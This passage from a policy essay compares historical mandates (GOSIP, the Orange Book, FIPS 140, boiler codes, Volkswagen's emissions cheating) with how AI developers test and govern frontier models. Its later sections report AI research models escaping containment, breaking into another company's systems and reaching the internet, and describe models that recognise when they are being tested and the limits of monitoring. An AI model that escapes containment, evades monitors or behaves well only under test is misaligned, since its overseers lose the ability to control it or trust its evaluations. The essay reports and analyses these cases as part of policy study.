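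| GOSIP, 1990 | US agencies, when buying | No | Few | Growing TCP/IP and large proprietary networks | Rarely, since agencies policed themselves | Lost |
| GSM, 1987 | Governments; operators by agreement | Yes, in the reserved frequencies | Not in 1987, but soon after the 1991 date | Separate national analogue systems | A rival system had no right to the frequencies | Won |
| MAC and HD-MAC, 1986 and 1992 | Satellite broadcasters and makers of sets | In one satellite band only | Few, and very expensive | PAL or SECAM sets in most homes | Openly, because Astra's use of PAL was legal | Lost |
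| Clipper, 1994 | Nobody | No | One telephone device | DES and free software | Not applicable | Lost |
| AES, 2001 | US agencies | Not at first | Yes | DES and Triple DES, both in wide use | Products lacked a validation certificate | Won |
| EU common charger, 2024 | Anyone selling covered devices in the EU | Yes, for wired charging | Yes | Mainly Apple's Lightning | Authorities could take devices off the market | Won |
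| US federal IPv6, from 2005 | US agencies | Only in part, from 2020 | Yes | Almost the whole internet | Agencies' own reports and tests of public websites | Undecided |
| Bulk email rules, 2024 | Large senders to Gmail and Yahoo | Yes | Yes | Most existing email practice | Mail bounced or went to spam | Largely won |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often compatibility mandates succeed. They do rule out explaining the results simply by who issued the standard or how many people it bound. Governments and formal standards bodies both issued winners and losers, and the AES order and GOSIP bound much the same agencies with different results.

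Working products come closest to being necessary for a mandate to succeed. Every mandate that clearly won had them by the time people were expected to switch. The products did not have to exist when the mandate was issued, since GSM's frequencies were set aside about four years before its networks were due to open. Europe's deadline for third-generation mobile networks passed without working products, and the few HD-MAC products were too expensive. Without such products, blocking a rival standard only delays it, as JANET's managers found.

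IPv6 has worked for years, but good products were not enough to make its mandates succeed. Most of the winning mandates also penalized staying on the old standard and had a way to check adoption without relying on the user's word. A packet switch, a mail server or a market inspector could detect whether the new standard was in use. GOSIP had no such check on what agencies ran.

The rival's installed base matters partly because it affects whether anyone dares to shut off the old standard. The ARPANET's managers could risk cutting off a few dozen angry sites. The 1992 television directive exempted existing broadcasts "so as not to jeopardize the present market or inconvenience users", according to its preamble. That exemption left most viewers with no reason to buy a new set. A mandate can sometimes avoid the problem by adding to the old standard instead of replacing it. For example, Google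 left email in place for its billions of users and asked large senders to attach proof of who they were.

### Why AES won with the old ciphers still in use

AES won even though its mandate did not close off the old option, so it does not fit this pattern. Like GOSIP, which failed to establish OSI, the AES mandate bound only federal agencies and left them other choices. Route Fifty reported in 2001 that AES would coexist for the foreseeable future with Triple DES, which runs the older DES cipher three times. NIST stopped approving Triple DES for new encryption only after 2023, long after AES had won.

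AES was worth using even for those under no obligation to use it. That explains its success better than the size of the federal market, which GOSIP also had. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that found a DES key in under three days, so DES users needed a replacement. Triple DES was secure enough but slow. A company that added AES could still communicate with those that hadn't, because encryption software can hold several ciphers and pick one that both ends support.

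An agency that ran OSI alongside TCP/IP could still reach everyone it had reached before, but it could reach hardly anyone new. Two computers that both had AES got faster or safer encryption as soon as they used it, however few others had it. A compatibility mandate therefore has to make the new standard worth using for the people who must use it, either by removing the old option or by requiring a standard they would have wanted anyway.

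The same test explains why Clipper did so badly as a voluntary standard. Unlike other encryption, it had an extra key that helped the police and put the phone's owner at risk. Customers had no reason of their own to choose it over a product without that key. To make them use it, the government would have had to ban the alternatives, including software that people could already copy for free.

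## Safety and security mandates, and how they fail

An agency that adopted AES got better encryption for itself, but most safety standards offer less to the people who have to follow them. As with the factory boilers described earlier, the owner pays to protect other people and gains almost nothing when other owners do the same. Without enforcement, common practice may settle at a level that suits owners but is too low for everyone else.

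In the earlier model of TCP/IP and OSI, a buyer's choice depended on how many other users each network could reach. A safety rule involves a different calculation. Suppose that following the rule properly costs a company 10 and brings it 2 in benefits of its own, such as fewer breakdowns. Faking compliance costs 1, an inspector detects the fake with probability q, and the fine is 20. The company does better to comply properly if

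10 − 2 < 1 + 20q

which means that the inspector has to catch more than 35 percent of fakes. Doubling the fine lowers that figure to 17.5 percent. But if the inspector only reads the company's documents, q may be close to zero, and then even a huge fine has little effect. The numbers are illustrative, and they leave out conscience, lawsuits and reputation, which make many companies behave better than this.

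A company that pays for safety equipment can lose customers to one that doesn't, so it may welcome a rule that binds both. But a company that dislikes a safety rule usually has no rival network to join, so it has to deal with the rule somehow if it wants to stay in business. The mandate can then fail in four ways. The company may comply only on paper. It may game the test by designing a product to pass rather than to be safe. The standard may become obsolete because products change faster than the rules, or faster than anyone can check them. Or the regulated companies may capture the standard and shape it to suit themselves.

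### The Orange Book

The closest historical parallel to government testing of AI models is probably the US government's attempt to rate the security of commercial computers. In 1970 a Defense Department task force reported that no computer of the time could safely hold classified files while people without clearance were using it. The department first paid researchers to build one that could, then in the late 1970s decided instead to publish criteria for computer companies to meet in their ordinary products. Lipner (2015) tells this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, partly from experience. He reviewed the criteria and later managed a project at Digital Equipment that aimed for the highest rating.

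In 1981 the National Security Agency (NSA) set up a centre to test products. The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover, appeared in August 1983. It had seven classes, each including the requirements of the classes below it. The counts in this table are sums of Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it required | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
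|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing | – |
| C1 | Logins and control over who can open a file, if only by group | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of security-related events, and clearing of storage before another user gets it | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret" on files and users, with access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A structured design, a formal security model, and a search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
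| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical methods to show that the design fits the security model | 4 |

From B1 upwards, a program working with secret files could not write to a file that people with lower clearance could read, even if its user wanted it to. The rule defended against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly copying data.

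The NSA's centre expected companies to start at C2, treat B1 as "training wheels" and then build the higher-rated systems the military needed. Few did, and by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems were rated B2 or above. Commercial customers did not want the label rules, and the Naval Research Laboratory found that an experimental military message system built on them was almost unusable. Chokhani (1992) also cited the cost of the mathematical work for A1 and export controls on systems rated B3 or higher as obstacles. Digital Equipment cancelled its A1 project in 1990 because too few customers would have bought it.

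### What an evaluation involved

Chokhani describes the process as it stood in 1992:

1. Two or three evaluators visited the company and judged whether the product's overall design could earn the rating.
2. While the company built the product, a team of three to five advised on what the criteria meant for it.
3. A team of five to eight took training in the product's internal design, studied the documents and wrote an assessment of 100 to 200 pages, which a board of experts reviewed.
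4. The team ran the company's tests and its own. The company fixed what they found, and the centre awarded the rating.

In about 1996 the centre expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take roughly a year after the product passed a readiness check. According to NCSC's *The Computer Security Evaluation Frequently Answered Questions*, companies should ideally pass that check about eight months before release, so even on the ideal timetable the rating would arrive about four months after the product went on sale. Evaluation at the top of the scale could take much longer. It took five years for Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network. The centre charged no fee, but preparing for an evaluation could cost a company a great deal.

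Ratings depended heavily on how evaluators read the criteria. A 1982 draft had named RACF, a security product for IBM mainframes, as an example of C2. Two years later the centre rated it C1, apparently because it did not clear old data from storage before reuse. IBM's engineers thought that clearing the data would slow the system too much, but a competing product did it and was rated C2. The criteria did include that requirement in writing. But by the mid-1980s evaluators were also demanding detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at those levels. Even companies acting in good faith hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that their own developers did not use.

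A rating covered one release of the software on one type of hardware, so even a minor revision could require a new evaluation. The centre eased this for the lower rating classes by training companies' own staff to check changes and present them for approval. Networks were a bigger problem. By the time the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) appeared, the main reason to buy a new computer was to connect it to others, but none of the rated computers had network software in its evaluated version. An agency that installed such software formally voided the rating and added untested code that could affect security.

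### "C2 by '92"

In July 1987 a government committee, NTISSC, tried to create demand for rated products. Its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987) gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2-level protection on computers whose users had different rights to see classified or sensitive information. The slogan was "C2 by '92", but an agency could grant itself a written exception if compliance would cost too much, make no technical sense or delay its work.

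In July 1992, the month of the deadline, Chokhani counted 16 products on the official evaluated list and 30 still under evaluation. The centre completed the most evaluations in 1994, when it finished 17, compared with four in 1991. The policy probably encouraged companies to seek ratings, but most ratings came after the deadline.

Lipner thinks the initiative achieved what it set out to do. Most large manufacturers put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, so agencies got C2 largely by default. But the policy called for C2-level protection without requiring an evaluated product. The Department of the Navy's *Controlled Access Protection* defined that protection as a set of functions, with assurance matched to local risk. An office that read the policy this way could turn on logins and event logging in an unrated system and consider itself compliant.

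Indirect evidence suggests that agencies bought ordinary commercial products instead. The policy did not cover single-user personal computers. Most of these ran MS-DOS, which lacked many of the features required even for C1. Officials sometimes wrote strong security requirements into requests for proposals and then waived them. Highly rated systems were expensive and were behind the market by the time they received their rating. The original version of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product rated A1, sold fewer than 30 copies. In about 1996 the NSA was still "developing policy" on using the products its own staff had evaluated. The evaluators ran their electronic discussions on a B2-rated computer, but had to put their website on another machine because the rated one lacked the necessary network features.

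Windows NT 4.0 shows how late a rating could be. It went on sale in 1996 and, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999), received its C2 rating on 2 December 1999. Its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale eleven weeks later. The NT 4.0 evaluation did include networking.

The features C2 required are now common, which is the best argument that the Orange Book changed practice. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added the features anyway. He is more confident that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products, especially when government customers did not value the changes it asked for.

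### The Common Criteria

The NSA's centre evaluated only American companies' products. Other countries set up their own schemes, so a company that sold abroad might need two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s the Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. It dropped the single ladder of classes. A seller now wrote down its security claims for a product, and a commercial laboratory checked them. Buyers could also publish a "protection profile" that set out what they needed. In the United States the seller chose the laboratory and negotiated the price with it, which gave the laboratory some reason to be accommodating, although government staff reviewed its work.

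This time the rule did require evaluation: from July 2002, agencies buying commercial security products for national security systems had to choose ones that had passed a Common Criteria evaluation or a separate test of their encryption. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, shows that sellers responded. The American list of evaluated products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. Of 18 agencies that had bought listed products, 15 reported benefits. Officials said almost every evaluation uncovered flaws and the average one led to two or three fixes.

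But ten of the 18 agencies complained that the listed products were not the latest versions, and seven could not find products they needed. According to FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco manager said that approval commonly took 10 to 18 months and that a product could be obsolete by the end. If the laboratory found a flaw in one of a product's features, the rules also let the seller remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, so the product could be certified with the flaw still in it.

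GAO found that nobody had measured whether the process made products more secure. The laboratories knew how many flaws they had found, but confidentiality agreements with sellers discouraged anyone from collecting the figures. In the late 1990s, outside researchers began publishing security holes in commercial software and, as Lipner tells it, evaluated products did no better under attack than others. The countries that ran the Common Criteria eventually replaced long examinations of design documents with narrow requirements and specified tests. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Lipner had by then spent years running a rival approach, Microsoft's own programme for writing secure software, but the scheme's officials reached that conclusion about their own work.

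The Common Criteria has meanwhile kept spreading, and 31 nations used it by 2023, according to NIAP (2023), the American body in charge. But wide adoption doesn't show that a security standard works, since it can gain users for twenty years without stopping many break-ins. Adoption would have been enough to judge whether OSI had succeeded, because a network protocol does its job when people use it.

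### FIPS 140, a purchasing rule that held

The separate encryption test came from FIPS 140, a NIST standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that does a product's encryption. US agencies encrypting sensitive information must use modules that an accredited laboratory has tested and a joint American and Canadian programme has validated. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. GOSIP was also a federal purchasing standard, but agency heads could waive it. Congress abolished waivers for security standards like FIPS 140 in 2002.

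Companies take the rule seriously enough to pay for validation. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a validation can easily cost more than $200,000 and takes 18 to 30 months. According to Lawlor (2025), a talk by a member of a test laboratory, about 100 companies had 243 modules in the laboratories in September 2025, and another 236 modules were with the government programme.

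The programme could not keep up with submissions, and NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog" in June 2022. It began accepting modules under the latest version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, that year, but only 19 had been validated by early 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then offered interim certificates to companies that had been waiting since before 2024. These lasted two years instead of five and came from a less rigorous review, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains. atsec, a test laboratory, thought the queue had become much shorter by late 2024, but Lawlor disagreed. By his figures, the programme had a staff of about 15 and issued seven validations in August and September 2025. At that rate, it would have needed more than five years to clear the 236 modules already in the queue.

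To end the queue by mid-2026, NIST planned to review some simpler modules less fully. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, a supplier's announcement from that May, Archer (2026) credits the programme with continuing to work to shorten the wait. The queue still existed on 24 November, when NIST was still telling companies in its *Modules In Process List* that it would assign reports to reviewers "as resources become available".

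Delay does more harm in security than in most fields because software has to be repaired when flaws are found. A FIPS 140 certificate, like an Orange Book rating, covers a particular version. If a company fixes a dangerous flaw in a validated module, the corrected version has no certificate until the programme approves the change. An agency must then choose between approved code with a known flaw and safer code that it isn't supposed to use. Lawlor reported that by October 2025 companies could no longer submit changes to modules validated under the older FIPS 140-2. A company that repaired one would have had to seek a new validation under FIPS 140-3 and join the queue. Agencies could still buy FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems until 21 September 2026.

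The FIPS 140 mandate stayed effective, unlike GOSIP, because an official can look up a certificate in a minute and a company without one loses the sale. The same check can also keep an agency using old code.

### Boiler codes

In 1880, the year engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), 159 boilers exploded in the United States, according to the society's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. A boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* had killed more than 1,100 people in 1865, and another at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 in 1905. Massachusetts passed a boiler law two years later, and other states began to write their own rules. In 1911 ASME started work on the code that almost every state later adopted.

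The code benefited manufacturers as well as the public. When each state had its own rules, a boiler that was legal in Massachusetts might be illegal in Ohio, whereas a shared code let a factory sell one design widely. The safety standard was thus also a compatibility standard, which made it easier for companies to support. The law provided inspectors who could look at the boiler itself, along with other things that the manufacturers' interest alone did not supply.

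Figures from the end of the century suggest a large improvement, though they measure something different. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. These totals are far higher than 159, but they include mechanical faults and operating errors that caused no explosion. Deaths are a better guide, and ACHR News' *Report cites causes of boiler accidents* gives the Board's figures as nine in 1998 and 21 in 1999, including deaths from other pressure vessels. The Brockton explosion alone killed almost three times as many people as all the accidents in 1999.

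The code doesn't explain all of the decline in boiler accidents. Steel improved, electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, and insurance companies had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s. But boilers were still in use, and the causes of the remaining accidents are consistent with the construction rules having helped. The Board's report attributed those accidents mainly to operator error and poor maintenance, which a construction code does little to prevent.

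ASME chooses expert volunteers to write and interpret its boiler code. Many of them work for companies that make boilers or boiler parts, so capture is a constant risk. In 1971 Hydrolevel was a new competitor to the leading American maker of a safety device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A vice president of the established company was also vice chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the committee's chairman helped arrange an official-looking reply to an enquiry. The reply implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the established company's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under competition law. The boiler code survived the scandal, and the ruling gave standards bodies a financial reason to watch their own committees.

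### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a binding government test for years while defeating its purpose. American rules limited nitrogen oxide emissions from cars because these gases contribute to smog and lung disease. Technicians checked compliance by running the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on when these matched the test, and turned them down on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency alleged that the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit on the road. The agency's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen soon said that some 11 million worldwide had the software.

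Drivers had little reason to complain, because weaker controls made the cars cheaper to build and more convenient to run. The people who breathed the fumes were not customers and could not tell one car's exhaust from another's.

More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every one. In the earlier calculation, q would have stayed near zero even if regulators had tested ten times as often. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The BMW's result shows that a company could meet the standard in normal driving.

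The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception only when American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars and repair the harm. In 2017 the European Union began to require tests of new car models on ordinary roads, where a car's software has more difficulty detecting a test. A similar problem has since appeared with AI models that can detect when someone is testing them.

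### When safety mandates change practice

Volkswagen's regulators had strong powers but a weak test. The power to keep a product off the market helps because it makes the company prove its case, and the threat of losing its 2016 models eventually made Volkswagen confess. But Volkswagen had been selling cars under that same power since 2008. A mandate is more likely to change practice if someone independent examines the product as people actually use it, at times and in ways the company can't predict. A boiler inspector who visits the boiler room comes close to this, but an evaluator who tests a computer without its network connection isn't examining it as people use it.

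The checkers also have to keep up with the product. Boiler designs change slowly enough for a committee of volunteers to do so. Software companies issue new versions every few weeks, so a certificate soon applies to a version that customers should no longer be running. Approving a company's process for making changes is faster than testing every change, as the Orange Book's evaluators discovered, but it relies more on the company's honesty. NIST made a similar trade with its interim certificates, accepting less scrutiny to reduce delay. Employing more reviewers would reduce the need for such trades, since fifteen people were too few for a rule that governed encryption throughout the federal government.

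Safety mandates work better when people can see and count the harm. Everyone in Brockton knew the boiler had exploded, and investigators could ask why. Data theft is harder to notice because the thief usually copies a file and leaves the original in place, so the owner and the evaluator may not learn that the protection failed. The Common Criteria's managers could have collected the flaws that laboratories found and compared evaluated products with others after release. Without such records, they took years to discover that much of the evaluation work was not making products safer.

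A standard also works better when somebody loses money if it fails. A company that insures boilers pays for the explosions, so it has a reason to hire good inspectors and listen to them. The laboratories that evaluated software got their fee even if an intruder later broke in.

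## How AI developers test and manage risk in practice

Agencies that ignored GOSIP had an obvious alternative, TCP/PI, which was a single published set of protocols. The argument that AI safety mandates will lose in the same way assumes that AI developers also have a common practice. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, seem to share a broad approach. They mostly publish safety frameworks, test their models before release and let outsiders test some of them. But Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that these companies "largely set their own rules".

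### From training to release

OpenAI described its risk management process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the process has three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next one.

1. *Research.* OpenAI trains the model on computers with no connection to the internet. It does not yet trust the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend, so it relies on containment and monitoring.
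2. *Internal use.* Employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions. It also replays records of past programming jobs to see how the model behaves in them.
3. *Release.* OpenAI runs more tests, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools and publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Outsiders test the most capable models. After release, OpenAI looks for customers who are using the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

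Anthropic's process is broadly similar. It tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, publishes system cards, and runs classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and explains why it thinks their benefits justify their risks.

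The elements that such policies share include conditions for halting development, a schedule for testing, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities. The policies are alike partly because of imitation. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and hoped that others would draw on it. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. METR cautions that each policy is distinct.

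### Three frameworks compared

The companies differ most visibly in what they test for and what they must do when a model reaches a threshold. The Google DeepMind column describes the company's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities with a threshold | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by the AI itself; automating research | Helping to make biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Helping to make weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulating people; AI research; early work on AI that evades control |
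| Example of a threshold | The model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | "Critical" for cyberattacks: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | The model helps enough with major cyberattacks to add severe harm |
| What follows | Stronger safeguards and a published account of the risk; delay in some competitive situations | At "High", no release until safeguards are sufficient; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | A written case for safety before release |
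| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the company's trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Internal review bodies |

AI developers' policies differ in what they require for a model that is extremely good at hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first of its models to do so. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, that rating requires safeguards even if the company never plans to release the model. Such a model would probably also reach Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, but that would lead to a review before release. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking skill alone would not trigger any of its planned safeguards. Anthropic can still take precautions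 voluntarily. It and OpenAI have both released some models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The companies also disagree about manipulation. Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in 2025, the same year that OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does cover manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

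Safety practices vary more widely among other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. It ranked Meta fourth and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its grades depend on what the graders value. Still, failing grades for three companies on three continents make it hard to say that most of the market follows the leaders' methods.

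### How quickly a company can rewrite its rules

By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy, four of them since February. Some changes were small. In May 2025, for example, the company narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it said it had put that standard into effect.

The February 2026 change was much larger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

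Its replacement depends on what other companies do. Suppose Anthropic is about to build a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it promises to match them, and to delay until it does. If a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic was no longer required to pause, though it clarified in April that it remained free to do so in any circumstances.

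This is the problem of the two factories on the lake. Anthropic similarly argues that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also writes that its recommendations for the whole industry would best be carried out through outside bodies with authority over every relevant developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since Anthropic also added Risk Reports and outside review. But the episode shows that nobody outside the company could hold it to its promise when the promise became burdensome.

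Applying the thresholds also requires a good deal of judgment. Two weeks before replacing the old policy, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In the same notice, Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was becoming hard and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI has moved faster, and in the other direction. In July 2026 one of its research models escaped containment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. By early September it required an alignment test before employees could use Astra widely. Later that month it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days because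 another research model had gained limited access to the internet.

At the end of September it published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, similar to those used by airlines and nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. Seven weeks later, *Managing frontier AI risk* presented them as part of its process, a step that would probably have taken a formal standards body years.

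OpenAI paused in August, but Anthropic, which had dropped its promise to pause, did not. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. Each company may have been right about its own models, but they were not following a common rule.

AI developers that set their own rules can fix problems quickly. OpenAI fixed a flaw in its containment within weeks, whereas a company that repairs a validated encryption module may wait far longer for a new certificate. But developers can also loosen their rules just as quickly.

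### One model, two scores

Even if two companies set the same threshold, they could disagree about whether a model had reached it, because test results can depend heavily on the procedure. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, passes back its moves and determines what it can remember between moves.

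In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI reran the test, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead of cutting it off, and the score roughly tripled, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, replied that a single setup without any company's special settings kept the comparison fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

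By September ARC Prize was publishing results from both the standard and the adapted harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with the adapted one, which preserved its reasoning. Testing with the adapted harness also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, so extra spending does not explain the higher score. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

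If these were scores on a hacking test, and a law required extra safeguards above 80 percent, the same model would fall below the threshold in one laboratory and far above it in another, even if both tested it honestly.

ARC Prize and OpenAI each had a point. A common setup is better for comparing companies, and an adapted one is better for finding out what a model can do. For dangerous abilities, finding out what the model can do usually matters more, because a criminal or a hostile government will use whatever setup works best. But developers have less reason to look for that setup when they test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had every reason to look for the setup that made its model score highest on puzzles, whereas a high score on a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen means the company needs expensive safeguards.

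Many frameworks promise to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, but this promise is hard to check. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It had also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. These explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but it was judging its own work.

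### Tests that models recognise

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This further weakens alignment tests, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test can get the same score as one that always behaves well. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect laboratory tests, but a language model may recognise a test because the task looks artificial.

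Any fixed test protocol is less reliable if models can recognise it, whoever writes it. An official protocol might be easier to recognise, because governments tend to publish their procedures and the text could end up in training data. A company can keep its tests secret and change them often, but secrecy does not help if the tasks look unlike real work. Anthropic declined to guarantee that it would always meet its own recommendations on sabotage, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

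One response is to make tests resemble real work, as OpenAI does when it replays old programming jobs. Another is to monitor what models do outside tests. In the September escape, a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's monitors caught it within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later, but no one stopped the work for another two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

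Monitoring has limits too. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on 25 interviews with experts, says that safety increasingly depends on monitoring, audits before release, and investigations after something goes wrong. It warns that all three could weaken as models improve. A developer's current methods could therefore become obsolete even if no government replaces them.

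### Why developers have not agreed on common rules

AI companies discuss these practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes advice on how to assess dangerous capabilities, which its members are not required to follow. In 2025, the members agreed to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their safeguards.

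On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's Lehane offered to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, starting with how to monitor models, and also asked Congress for mandatory ones. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents, which suggests that the industry did not yet have them.

Between those two announcements, on 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for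 safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question that November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators, according to *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

The suit's claims are only allegations, and the legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to. A shared method for scoring a test looks like ordinary standard-setting, although the case against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers showed that standard-setting can also break competition law. An agreement to stop training above a certain score looks more like a promise among competitors to limit what they produce, but it is also what would keep a company from gaining by continuing to train while others pause. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the kind of rule that Anthropic said it could not follow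 alone.

The discussion has continued despite the suit. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to require safeguards before each increase in capability.

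### What developers share and what only looks alike

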